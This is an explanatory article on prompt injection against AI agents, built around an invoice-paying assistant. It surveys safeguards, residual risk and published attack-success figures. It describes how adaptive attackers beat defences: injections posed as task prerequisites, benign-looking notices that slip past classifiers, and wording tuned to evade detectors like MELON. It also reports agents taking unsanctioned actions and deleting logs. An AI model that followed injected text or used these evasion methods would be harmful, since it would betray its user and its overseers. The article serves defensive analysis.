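# What security controls for AI agents cannot guarantee

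## Agents, their safeguards and what residual risk means

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools. It can search a mailbox, open web pages, run code, send messages or pay bills, and it does so with the authority of the person who set the task. Much of what it reads comes from other people. Security controls are measures that developers and operators use to keep a stranger's text, or the model's own mistake, from leading to a harmful action. They include training the model, ordinary software that blocks certain tool calls, limits on what the agent can reach, and people who approve its more serious actions. Some chance of harm remains even with all of these controls in place, and security engineers call it residual risk.

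### How an agent works

*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how agents fail and what helps, defines an agent by its loop. The agent receives a high-level goal from a person, breaks it into sub-tasks, acts by calling tools, observes the results, updates its plan, and repeats until it reaches the goal or a stopping condition. The definition also includes that people check on the agent much less often than it acts.

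Suppose a bookkeeper tells an AI office assistant to read this month's supplier emails and pay the invoices that are due. The assistant's model only takes in and puts out text, so it cannot access the mailbox or the bank directly. A surrounding program sends it the operator's standing instructions, the bookkeeper's request and a description of the available tools, such as one that searches mail and one that makes payments. The model first outputs a request to search the mailbox. The program runs the search, adds the emails to the text so far and calls the model again. The model then outputs a request to the payment tool, specifying a payee, an account and an amount. The program makes the payment, adds the bank's confirmation to the text and calls the model once more.

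The model's decisions affect the world only through tool calls, which ordinary software can inspect or refuse before they take effect. Tool calls also make the model's mistakes more serious. Syed and colleagues point out that a person can usually check and correct a chatbot's false statement, while an agent with access to a financial account may turn the same error into an action that is hard to reverse.

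Before a model can process text, software cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and lines them up in a single row. The operator's instructions, the bookkeeper's request and the suppliers' emails all go into that row. Developers can put markers around each part, but the markers are tokens too. The model predicts a likely next token from the row, then the one after that. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) traces many weaknesses in language-model applications to the lack of separate channels for data and instructions.

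Most of the time, models follow the user's request and treat an email as material to work on. But they learn this behavior in training, and nothing in their architecture enforces it.

### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

Prompt injection exploits this weakness. An attacker places instructions in what the model reads so that the model obeys them as if they came from its user. In the direct form, the attacker is the user and types instructions meant to override those of the application's developer. In the indirect form, the attacker has no access to the system, but puts instructions in a web page, document or email and waits for an agent to read them during someone else's task.

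In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and Abdelnabi (2023) gave an early account of indirect prompt injection. They noted that people had previously assumed that only the user prompts the model. They showed that attackers could work remotely, by planting text where an application was likely to retrieve it, and demonstrated this on real products, among them the GPT-4 chat in Microsoft's Bing. In an everyday example, a recruiter asks a model to score CVs, and one candidate has hidden a line in his CV telling the model to approve him.

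*Who Is Your Agent Serving?*, a preprint from October 2026, separates three parties: a user with a legitimate task $G_u$, an agent acting for that user, and an external source whose content $X_e$ the agent consults. The attacker controls part of that content, $M_a \subset X_e$. He has no authority to direct the agent, but his text can end up directing it. The agent cannot avoid $M_a$ by refusing to read $X_e$, because it needs $X_e$ to do the job, just as an assistant that pays invoices needs to open emails from suppliers.

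Computer security had a name for this kind of problem long before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates users' code, kept usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the engineers had given it permission to write there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing records because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, even though the user did not.

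Hardy concluded that the compiler held authority from two sources, its home directory and the user who ran it, and could not specify which one it was using for which file. The engineers first added a system call that let a program switch between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy came to favour capabilities, tokens that each identify a file and authorise writing to it. The user hands the compiler a capability for his own output file. He has no capability for the billing file, so he cannot give it to the compiler as the output file.

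An agent that reads email from strangers and can make payments on its user's behalf is a deputy of this sort. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance written with the American, Canadian, New Zealand and British cyber-security agencies, describes a scenario in which a procurement agent has broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and inherits the agent's privileges, which let him alter contracts and approve payments. Because a trusted agent carried out every step, the audit logs look normal and nobody notices for some time.

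### Why the SQL remedy does not carry over

Many engineers approach prompt injection with SQL injection in mind. SQL is the language programs use to send commands to databases. If a program pastes text from a web form straight into a SQL command, a visitor can type a fragment of SQL into the form and the database will execute it. Parameterised queries prevent this. The programmer sends the database a command with blanks in it, and the database works out the command's structure before the visitor's text fills the blanks as plain values. The database therefore cannot run any input as a command, even in an attack that nobody has invented yet.

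NIST likens the flaw behind prompt injection to the one behind SQL injection. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), calls the comparison dangerous. The two positions conflict less than they appear to, because NIST is describing the cause and the post is concerned with the remedy. The causes are similar, since in both cases a system mistakes data for instructions. But a prompt has no equivalent of the blank that a parameterised SQL query reserves for data. A developer can enclose an email in markers and tell the model to treat everything between them as data, but the markers work only to the extent that the model has learned to follow them.

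A parameterised query relies on the database engine's existing distinction between instructions and data. David C wrote that a language model makes no such distinction, because inside it "there is only ever 'next token'". He therefore proposed treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". Hardy's engineers could rebuild their system so that the compiler specified which authority it was using, but nobody knows how to do the same inside a model.

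He wrote that there is "a good chance" that developers will never properly mitigate prompt injection the way they did SQL injection, which is a forecast, not a proof. (Whether a proof exists is discussed later.) Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026) reports that Ariel Fogel, a researcher at the security vendor Pillar Security, still described the problem as unsolved at a trade conference that year.

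The NCSC's concern also comes from the history of SQL injection. Attacks peaked around 2010, when websites widely depended on databases but few had adopted the fix. The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away* lists Sony Pictures, LinkedIn and the Indian government among the victims of that decade. The defaults changed only after years of breaches, even though SQL injection had a complete fix.

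### Five families of safeguard

Model-level defences rely on how a model interprets text. Developers train the model to prioritise its instructions over instruction-like text in the data, mark untrusted content, or run a classifier, often a second model, that looks for injected instructions before the agent reads them. These measures make attacks harder, but how often attacks still get past them has to be measured. David C described them all as attempts to overlay the concepts of instruction and data on a technology that has neither. He was especially wary of filters that block known bad phrases, because an attacker can endlessly reword a sentence.

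A policy monitor is ordinary software outside the model that allows or denies each tool call by fixed rules. It might check that a payee appears on a list. It does not interpret the email, so persuasive wording in the email does not affect its decision. Information-flow control adds labels that record where each piece of data came from and how secret it is, and the system checks these labels before an action can use the data. A rule might then refuse any payment to an account number that came only from an email. David C wanted designers to put most of their effort into deterministic safeguards like these. He also repeated an "attractively simple" principle from an exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, which says that a model that processes a party's information should drop to that party's privileges. Applied strictly, the principle would make the invoice assistant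 very safe but quite useless, because the assistant would lose the payment tool when it opened its first supplier email. The Record reported that one of the principle's proponents conceded it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

Restricted permissions work earlier still, by keeping dangerous tools and data out of the agent's reach. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give two examples of permissions that are too broad: a calendar bot that can see everybody's meetings and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. A sandbox confines the code an agent runs to an isolated environment. How well either control works depends on the details. Fogel described attacks in which a list of permitted commands helped the attacker because it contained every command the attack needed, and others in which the agent's own output changed the limits of its sandbox.

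With human approval, the agent stops before certain actions and waits for a person to confirm. The joint guidance calls for mandatory approval at decision points and the ability to interrupt a running task. Syed and colleagues list the characteristic weaknesses as approval fatigue, when people confirm too many requests to read them properly, and automation bias, the tendency to trust what a machine proposes.

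Finally, logging records what the agent read, what it put out and which tools it called. It can help during an attack as well as afterwards. Attackers usually have to refine their attempts, so a run of failed tool calls may be an early sign of an attack, as David C noted. The agent must not be able to edit the record. In one scenario from the joint guidance, an insider asks a software-update agent to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent, which has the permissions, does both. Logging can help stop an attack only if somebody acts on it in time. After several frontier models took unsanctioned actions on the open internet, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the NCSC, said in August 2026 that detection after the fact "will not be enough" on its own.

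### Guarantees, measured rates and caps on damage

An operator who installs one of these safeguards may get any of three different things, and much confusion about agent security comes from mistaking one for another.

A guarantee is a property that holds for every input within a stated threat model, provided its stated assumptions are true. The parameterised query gives one. So does a policy monitor that refuses payments to accounts outside a list, assuming that every payment passes through the monitor, that the software has no exploitable bug and that the list is correct. The monitor guarantees that money will not go to an unlisted account, but not that the right listed supplier will get the right amount. Researchers have formally proved such properties for some designs.

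Testers measure an attack success rate by running a set of attacks against a defence and counting how many succeed. The result describes those attacks on that day, and it can mislead when an attacker gets to try again. For example, if a classifier misses one injected email in a hundred, and an attacker sends a hundred varied emails with independent chances of getting through, the chance that at least one does is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63 per cent. Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker who learns from failures may do better than this.

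A cap on damage limits the size of a loss, whatever its cause. If the payment software will not release more than a certain sum per month, the assistant cannot lose more than that in a month through payments, whether the cause is a fraudster or a misplaced decimal point. Strictly speaking, a cap is a guarantee about the size of a loss and rests on the same sort of assumptions, but it deserves a separate name because it gives no information about how often losses happen. Operators also need to be exact about what they have capped, because a limit on each payment does not cap the total across many payments.

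David C told readers to beware of products that claim to "stop" prompt injection. He was warning against vendors who present a measured rate as a guarantee.

### Threat models and residual risk

A security guarantee means little without a threat model, which specifies the attackers the defender has in mind, what they want, what they can reach and what they know. NIST's taxonomy supplies most of the vocabulary. It classifies attackers by goal (disrupting a system, making it misbehave, extracting private information or enabling misuse), capability and knowledge. Their knowledge ranges from full access to the model's internals to almost none. Indirect prompt injection requires only what NIST calls resource control, the ability to change something the model will read at run time. If an assistant reads a company's email, anyone who knows the company's email address has that ability.

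A reasonable threat model for the invoice assistant would therefore include a stranger who sends mail, and probably a criminal who has taken over a real supplier's mailbox. It might leave out an employee who can edit the list of approved payees, which is legitimate as long as nobody later claims that the resulting guarantee covers that employee.

Residual risk is the likelihood and severity of harm that remain once safeguards are in place. NIST's security glossary defines it similarly, as the portion of risk that remains after an organisation has applied its security measures. A safeguard can reduce risk by making harm rarer or less severe, and an operator needs to know which. Residual risk also includes harm that involves no attacker, such as when an agent misunderstands its user and pays the wrong bill. A threat model that lists only adversaries will not include this kind of harm.

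Writing for the NCSC in December 2025, David C said that prompt injection will remain a residual risk that no product or appliance can fully remove, so organisations have to manage it through how they design, build and operate the system. When they assess the impact, they should assume that an attacker has direct access to every tool the model can call. If the system's security cannot tolerate the remaining risk, "it may not be a good ...". This advice includes the option of not building the system, which security advice seldom does.

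Later official advice has been stricter in places. In May 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, including the NCSC, told organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. That August the NCSC issued interim advice recommending sandboxes, human oversight and tightly controlled access, with formal guidance still to come, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. An assistant that pays invoices is hard to reconcile with the May guidance, since Syed and colleagues put managing financial accounts in the second-highest of their four risk tiers, where failures do significant but recoverable harm.

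### The invoice assistant

That awkwardness makes the assistant a useful test case. The task is ordinary and very tempting to automate, and the operator has taken sensible precautions. As above, the bookkeeper asks the assistant to "read this month's supplier emails and pay the invoices that are due". Four safeguards apply between this request and any payment.

| Safeguard | What it does | What the operator gets | What it depends on |
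|---|---|---|---|
| Injection classifier | Screens each email for injected instructions before the agent reads it | A measured rate | Real attacks resembling those in the tests |
| List of approved payees | Refuses any payment to an account outside the list | A guarantee about where money can go | A correct list, and no route around the check |
| Payment cap | Refuses payments beyond a fixed limit | A cap on damage | A limit that covers the total as well as each payment |
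| Approval above a set sum | Holds larger payments until a person confirms them | A guarantee that the pause happens, and only a rate for the errors people catch | A reviewer with the time and information to judge |

The assistant can still fail in four ways. In a missed injection, an email carries instructions, the classifier lets it through and the model follows them. In semantic influence, an email contains no instruction for a classifier to find, but its content sways what the assistant concludes or chooses. In a misread request, nobody interferes, but the assistant takes the bookkeeper's words to mean something she did not intend. In a reasoning error, the assistant understands the request and the emails are honest, but it gets a step wrong before making the payment. Any of the four can lead to an authorised payment that the bookkeeper would never have made. The rules permit it because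 it goes to a listed supplier, is under the cap and is below the sum that needs approval.

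## Injected instructions that filters and trained models miss

Malicious instructions in an email can steer the invoice assistant only if both the classifier and the model's training fail to stop them. The newest models resist injection far better than their predecessors, but measured attack success rates still vary widely with the attacker and the number of attempts.

### Training a model to rank instructions

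Developers train models to rank instructions by source, an ordering called an instruction hierarchy. The operator's standing instructions come first, then the user's request, and text inside a tool result should carry no authority. To teach this order, developers give the model tasks in which lower-ranking text contains an instruction, then adjust its parameters to make responses that stick to the legitimate task more likely. After many such examples, the model will usually ignore injected instructions, including ones that did not appear in its training.

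A trained model still has to infer how much authority a sentence has from its wording, its position and the markers around it, and an attacker controls at least some of these. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) exploited this in StruQ, a defence that separates the prompt from the data and fine-tunes the model to obey only the prompt. They trained a second model to write text for the data portion, using reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards outputs that score well. The attack succeeded in every case they tried, mostly by imitating system-level instructions.

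The result was much the same for Meta SecAlign, a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 model fine-tuned to resist injection. Its developers had reported that attacks succeeded 2 per cent of the time on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does office tasks with tools and some of the tool results contain injections. An automated search for better-worded injections raised the success rate to 96 per cent.

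Research on image classifiers showed that training against a fixed set of attacks fails once someone writes new ones. Generating new attacks against the model during training did make classifiers robust, but only to the kinds of attack used in that training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes adversarial training with an automated attacker called GPT-Red. On OpenAI's GPT-Red tests of indirect injection, the share of queries on which the model resisted the attack rose from 96.23 to 99.79 per cent, which cut failures to about an eighteenth of their previous rate. Because GPT-Red was used for both training and testing, this result is better evidence that the model learned from the training than that it would resist attacks from other sources.

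OpenAI also built a browsing task in which the agent could reach a simulated message board full of improper instructions, such as to disclose private information. Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, followed them in 52 per cent of samples. Astra engaged with the board in 27 per cent of samples but never followed the instructions. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the task to provoke bad behaviour, so the 52 per cent figure is not an estimate of how often this happens in ordinary use.

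### Marking untrusted text

Marking untrusted text doesn't require retraining the model. Spotlighting separates trusted from untrusted text with special delimiters and adds instructions for how the model should treat each. Microsoft uses it alongside other measures, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted content, so that the prompt ends with the user's task.

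Both techniques assume that an injection works by distracting the model from the user's request, but often it doesn't need to. In tests by Nasr and colleagues, one common attack presented the malicious action as a prerequisite for the user's task. Reminding the model of that task does little to stop such an attack, because the injected text claims to serve it. For example, an email to the invoice assistant might describe some further action as a condition of settling the invoice. This could be hard to recognize as an attack, because the assistant is supposed to settle invoices and real suppliers do set conditions.

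The benchmark's own fixed attacks had success rates as low as 1 per cent against the two prompting techniques, but the automated search succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time against both. The types of attack that worked showed no measurable difference with or without these prompts.

### Classifiers and hidden checks

An injection classifier is usually a small language model fine-tuned on both harmless text and known attacks. It scores each incoming item, and ordinary software blocks or replaces any item whose score crosses a threshold. Anthropic runs similar checks, called probes, on each tool result before the model acts on it.

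Classifiers have trouble with text that does not look like an attack. Many of the injections that got past them in the Nasr tests read like dull office notices about a new policy or a record that needed updating. Whether such a notice is hostile depends on who wrote it and what the user wants, and a classifier that receives only the notice lacks both pieces of information. Its operator could lower the threshold until it caught such notices, but it would then also flag a lot of ordinary business mail.

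Some defences use a hidden check instead. Data Sentinel gives a detector model the simple task of repeating a secret key while ignoring the incoming text. If the model fails to repeat the key, the text has presumably diverted it, and the system flags the text. This worked against attacks that replaced the task outright. It failed against an attack that redefined the task in terms close to the original, turning a request to judge a message's sentiment into a request to sort spam. The detector still repeated the key, so the system did not flag the text.

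To detect injected instructions, MELON runs the agent twice, once with the user's request and once with a neutral request to summarise the same tool results. If the second run makes one of the same tool calls, the call probably came from the tool results rather than the user's request. Without using any information about MELON, an automated search for successful injections still succeeded in 76 per cent of scenarios on a Llama model, because some injections happened to work only in the run with the user's request. A search that used full details of MELON's design soon found wording that worked during the user's task but not during the summary, and success rose to 95 per cent.

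### Twelve defences and an attacker who adapts

These results come from one large study, in which Nasr and colleagues at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, ETH Zürich and elsewhere attacked twelve defences. They tested ten against prompt injection and two against jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get forbidden output from the model. Most of the defences had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero, but in this study the rates exceeded 90 per cent for most of the twelve.

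The researchers considered attackers with three levels of access. A white-box attacker has the model's parameters and can calculate how a change in the input would alter the output. The other two are black-box attackers, who can only send inputs. One sees the model's probability scores, and the other sees just its final output. The researchers assumed plenty of computing power at every level because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much computation that would take.

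All the attacks followed the same loop of proposing text, scoring the result and revising the best candidates. In the agent tests, one language model wrote the candidates and another scored each from 1 to 10 on how close it came to succeeding, with up to 800 queries per scenario. Against classifiers, the attacker also saw the classifier's confidence score. In the reinforcement-learning tests, the attacking model received the methodology section of the paper describing the defence. In a separate contest, more than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes. They could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it processed their text, but did not know whether a defence was running.

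The table shows results for agents running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro model. The attack columns give the share of scenarios in which the attacker achieved their goal, and the last column gives the share of the user's tasks that the agent completed.

| Defence | One fixed attack | Adaptive search | User's tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 75% |
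| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 73% |
| Protect AI (classifier) | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| PIGuard (classifier) | 0% | 71% | 39% |
| PromptGuard (classifier) | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| Model Armor (classifier) | 28% | 90% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 58% |

Some of the gap between the two attack columns comes from repetition rather than adaptation, because the fixed attack used a single template while the search had hundreds of tries. But when the search succeeded, it typically needed only 13 to 46 queries, depending on the defence.

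GPT-5 Mini, an OpenAI model tested without any added defence, gave the clearest demonstration of what is wrong with fixed tests. It never fell for the fixed template, but the adaptive search succeeded against it in 75 per cent of scenarios. The model could handle one well-known wording and very little else. Developers often design a defence using published attacks, then test it on attacks from the same small set. In most of machine learning, this kind of overfitting wastes some effort but leaves a partly useful system. It is more serious in a security defence because attackers look for exactly the cases that the set left out.

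The conclusion that prompt-based defences add nothing fits GPT-5 Mini less well. With spotlighting on, the search succeeded in only 47 per cent of scenarios. This could be a real benefit or luck, since the researchers report high variance between runs. They expected a larger search budget to break GPT-5 Mini too, but did not test this.

In the 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search attacked, the search succeeded in 69 per cent and at least one person succeeded in each. But most human submissions failed. In the prompt-sandwiching challenge, for example, only 0.2 to 0.3 per cent of submissions against GPT-5 Mini worked. A vendor describing the contest could accurately report either that people broke every scenario or that very few submissions worked.

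An attacker who emails the invoice assistant would usually have less information than these researchers did. He cannot see the assistant's tool calls or its classifier's scores, although he may be able to practise on a copy of the same product. The exercise is also a poor guide to payments, because its 80 scenarios came from AgentDojo's messaging, travel and office-work suites. The researchers left out the banking suite, which they considered less realistic for agents at the time.

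### The developers' own figures

The models in that exercise date from 2025 or earlier. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, gives attack success rates by surface (what the agent works in), with and without safeguards. It reports rates for both attempts and scenarios, counting a scenario as broken if at least one attempt succeeded. The table compares Opus 5 with Opus 4.8, released two months earlier, both with extended thinking on.

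| Surface and tries per scenario | Model | No added safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, 200 tries | Opus 4.8 | 7.03% of attempts, 23 of 40 scenarios | 2.09%, 15 of 40 |
| Coding, 200 tries | Opus 5 | 0.56%, 13 of 40 | 0.18%, 4 of 40 |
| Computer use, 200 tries | Opus 4.8 | 7.14%, 7 of 14 | 5.11%, 8 of 14 |
| Computer use, 200 tries | Opus 5 | 0.54%, 1 of 14 | 0.25%, 1 of 14 |
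| Browser, 10 tries | Opus 4.8 | 31.5%, 81 of 129 | 0.08%, 1 of 129 |
| Browser, 10 tries | Opus 5 | 3.70%, 11 of 129 | 0%, 0 of 129 |

The safeguards are the probes in coding and in computer use, where the agent operates a graphical screen. In the browser, the safeguards are what Anthropic calls auto mode, which adds a classifier that can block dangerous tool calls before they run.

Resistance to injected instructions in computer use has improved quickly. In February, VentureBeat reported that a single attempt against Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time without safeguards. Within 200 attempts, attackers succeeded in 78.6 per cent of cases without safeguards and 57.1 per cent with them. Those percentages match eleven and eight scenarios out of fourteen, so the test set was probably the same one on which Opus 5 failed in a single scenario.

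A model's resistance to prompt injection on one surface is a poor guide to its resistance on another. In the browser without safeguards, attacks on Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded in 0.93 per cent of attempts, a lower rate than for Opus 5. Attacks on the more capable Claude Mythos 5 succeeded in 29.7 per cent, a far higher rate than for Opus 5, even though Mythos 5 did slightly better than Opus 5 in coding. An operator who chose Mythos 5 over Opus 5 for a browser agent because of its coding result would have had a much more vulnerable agent, unless they turned on auto mode, under which no attack on Mythos 5 succeeded.

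The protection safeguards provide also depends on which ones are used. In an earlier browser test of Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic measured an attack success rate of 8.0 per cent for the model alone. The safeguards from the browser extension's original preview barely lowered the rate, to 7.6 per cent, while improved ones lowered it to 1.4 per cent.

The Decoder's headline, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, is based on the zero in the table's last row. That zero holds only with auto mode on, and only for ten attempts in each of 129 environments that Anthropic built. The result limits how high the true rate could be but doesn't show that it is zero. The article also cites OpenAI's admission the previous December that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

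The attacker's strength also differed between tests. In coding, Anthropic tuned the automated attacker on earlier models before using it on the new ones, so part of the improvement may reflect attacks that fitted the older models better. But the attacker was also tuned on the same scenarios used in the test and had 200 tries at each. Real attackers usually don't know the deployment they are targeting, and each failed attempt makes them more likely to be noticed.

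To compare models from different companies, developers use a benchmark from Gray Swan, a security firm that runs red-teaming contests, made up of attacks recorded in such contests. Anthropic used 1,130 attacks that had worked across several models, spread over 28 scenarios. An attacker's estimated chance of success against Opus 5 was 0.2 per cent with one attempt and 2.0 per cent with fifteen. The figures were 0.5 and 5.5 per cent for Opus 4.8, and 3.1 and 20.0 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

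OpenAI reported 8.5 per cent within fifteen attempts for GPT-6 Astra in September, with safeguards on. This figure is not directly comparable with Opus 5's 2.0 per cent, because OpenAI used a larger collection of 1,810 attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 27.0 per cent on that collection and 20.0 per cent on the smaller one, so evidently either the collections differ in difficulty or the tested configurations did. The published numbers show that Astra improved greatly on Sol and Opus 5 on Opus 4.8, but they support little beyond that. They also measure resistance only to recorded attacks, which, however varied, are a fixed test set of the kind Nasr and colleagues warned about. Anthropic cites their warning in the same document.

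### What repeated attempts add

For $k$ independent attempts that each succeed with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success is

$$P_k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, is a good test of the formula because Gray Swan measured attack success after three different numbers of attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates of 4.7 per cent for one attempt, 33.6 per cent for ten and 63 per cent for a hundred. With $p = 0.047$, the formula predicts 38 per cent for ten attempts, which is close, and 99 per cent for a hundred, which is far too high.

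Targets differ, and this alone could explain the gap. Suppose that 63 per cent of them give way to 7.5 per cent of attempts each, and the remaining 37 per cent never give way. The average for one attempt is then $0.63 \times 0.075$, or 4.7 per cent. After ten attempts the expected share of broken targets is

$$0.63 \times \left(1-(1-0.075)^{10}\right) \approx 0.34,$$

and after a hundred it is 63 per cent. This toy model reproduces all three measurements almost exactly. It doesn't follow that real targets come in just two kinds, and the supposedly safe ones might fall to attempt number 500 or to a better attacker. But whenever targets are unequal, putting their average rate into the formula overstates how many will fall, because later attempts are partly wasted on targets that have fallen already or never will.

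Correlated attempts have a similar effect. If an attacker sends ten near-copies of one email and the first fails, the others will probably fail too, so the ten attempts give him only about the same chance of success as two or three independent ones. Three measured rates aren't enough to tell whether correlated attempts or unequal targets are the cause.

Anthropic counted both attempts and scenarios in its browser tests of Opus 5, so the results also show how the successful attacks were distributed. Without safeguards, 3.70 per cent of 1,290 attempts succeeded, or about 48. All of these were in eleven of the 129 scenarios, where more than four in ten attempts succeeded. If all scenarios were equally exposed, the formula would predict at least one success in about 40 of them. Either the eleven tasks were unusually vulnerable or the attacks written for them were unusually good.

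The 3.7 per cent average is therefore less useful to an operator than it looks. Attacks nearly always failed in some scenarios and succeeded almost half the time in others, and the operator does not know which kind his own agent resembles. The invoice assistant does the same sort of task every month, so it could face the higher success rate every time.

Correlation between attempts can also help the attacker, if he learns from each failure. When Nasr and colleagues attacked Data Sentinel, almost all the early attempts failed. Midway through, a few partly worked, and the attacking model quickly refined them into reliable attacks. Using the success rate of the first few attempts in the formula would have predicted far too little success.

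An attacker can also make many attempts with a single injection. Anthropic points out that an injection on a public page can reach every agent that reads the page. At a success rate of 0.2 per cent per encounter, a million readings would produce 2,000 successes on average. The actual total could be very different, because copies of one model reading the same words for similar tasks will tend to resist or follow the injection together.

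### Rare attacks and false alarms

Classifiers have a further problem that has nothing to do with clever wording. Most emails and web pages are harmless, so even a small rate of false alarms produces a large number of them. Suppose a classifier catches 98 per cent of hostile items and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless ones, and suppose that 100 items in a million are hostile. It will catch 98 of the 100 and miss two. It will also flag 1 per cent of the other 999,900, which is 9,999 items. The chance that a flagged item is really hostile is

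$$\frac{98}{98 + 9{,}999} \approx 0.0097,$$

or about one in a hundred. A person who has to review the alarms will open some hundred harmless emails for each attack. To make half the alarms genuine, the developer would have to cut the false-alarm rate a hundredfold, to about one in ten thousand, without losing any detection. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms, but it lets more attacks through.

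The proportion of alarms that are genuine depends heavily on the assumed share of hostile items. If one item in a thousand is hostile, about 9 per cent of alarms are genuine, and if one in a hundred is, about half are. A share measured on public web pages would not apply to a company's mailbox, especially one whose address appears on the company's purchase orders. The share also changes over time, because attackers send more hostile items when doing so benefits them.

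When software acts on false alarms without a reviewer, harmless content can be lost. Suppose the invoice assistant reads 30 supplier emails a month and the classifier withholds 1 per cent of harmless ones. By the same formula as before, the chance of losing at least one genuine email each month is $1 - 0.99^{30}$, or 26 per cent. Over a year the bookkeeper should expect three or four missing emails, some of which will be invoices, and she may well decide to switch the classifier off.

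In the table of attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the agent completed 39 per cent of the user's tasks with either the Protect AI classifier or PIGuard in place, down from 74 per cent without a defence. Protect AI also misclassified some of the secrets that attackers were after as attacks, and removed them. PromptGuard left the agent almost as useful as before, but the adaptive search still succeeded in 94 per cent of scenarios. PIGuard resisted the attacks best, but it is unclear how much of that resistance would remain if its developers tuned it to a false-alarm rate that users would accept. Nasr and colleagues still think classifiers are worth having, because they are easy to install and stop some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks.

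The 98 per cent in the example is also an average, taken over the attacks the classifier's developer had available. An attacker who can query the same classifier can discard every draft it flags and send only one that passes, so the classifier may miss nearly all of that attacker's hostile emails rather than two in a hundred.

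## Whether a complete defence is impossible in principle

Nasr and colleagues broke particular defences, which leaves open whether a better one could work every time. David C's forecast that developers will probably never fix prompt injection properly doesn't settle the question either. Since 2023 several groups have tried to prove that certain kinds of defence can never be complete. Their results are narrower than their papers' titles suggest, because each relies on assumptions that many real safeguards don't meet.

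### The missing boundary inside the model

The oldest argument that a complete defence is impossible is that nothing in a model's architecture stops it from obeying instructions in an email. Only its training does, so nobody can guarantee that it will treat every email purely as data.

Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, turned this into something researchers can measure. They treat a model as a function $g$ with two inputs, one for instructions and one for data. Take a task $s$, some data $d$ and a short extra request $x$, called a probe. A model that separates the two inputs well should behave very differently depending on which of them contains the probe. The separation score is the average difference,

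$$\text{sep}(g) = \mathbb{E}\,\mathcal{D}\big(g(s,\,x+d),\; g(s+x,\,d)\big),$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ measures how far apart two distributions of outputs are. A model that simply joined its two inputs together would score zero.

Nobody can compute this directly for a real model, so the researchers used probes with one-word answers. In one test, the model must classify the sentiment of a passage about a product launch, and the passage ends with the question "What is a group of crows called?" If "murder" appears in the output, the model has answered the question instead of treating it as text to classify. The practical score is the share of probes that the model leaves unanswered when they are in the data, counting only those it answers when they are among its instructions.

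On 9,160 such tests, nine models from 2023 and 2024 scored between 13.3 and 73.2 per cent without special prompting. More capable models often did worse than weaker ones in the same family, perhaps because they were better at doing both tasks at once. A carefully chosen prompt raised GPT-4's score from 20.8 to 95.3 per cent, but the model still answered hundreds of probes despite an explicit instruction not to. Fine-tuning raised the average score of the seven smaller models from 37.5 to 95.5 per cent, but it also made them less useful. They answered 50.0 per cent of the probes they were supposed to answer, down from 67.8 per cent.

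These scores are good evidence that models of that period had no reliable boundary, but they don't show that no model could have one. Zverev and colleagues acknowledged that experiments "can never prove" impossibility.

A later design, *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025), builds part of the boundary between instructions and data into the model. A model represents each token as a list of numbers, and *ASIDE* rotates those numbers by 90 degrees for every data token, so the same word has a different internal form in an email than in an instruction. The surrounding software decides which tokens are data, so an attacker can't relabel them by writing fake markers. In six models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, this raised the separation of instructions from data by 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points over ordinary markers and prompts. Average attack success fell from 14.7 to 4.9 per cent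 on one benchmark and from 45.6 to 28.1 per cent on another.

Some injections still worked, even though the model had the information it needed to recognise them as data. A simple classifier could read each token's role from the model's internal state at the first layer with perfect accuracy. But nothing forces the model to act on that information, whereas a database cannot execute a value that fills a blank in a parameterised query. The tests were single exchanges with small models, so they give little idea of how well the method would work in an agent.

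*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites the 2024 measurements to support the claim that separation "cannot be enforced inside the model". The measurements can't support a claim that strong. Later, the paper makes the more careful claim that defences inside the model give no guarantee, and notes that this is different from saying they always fail.

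### When an honest email and an attack look the same

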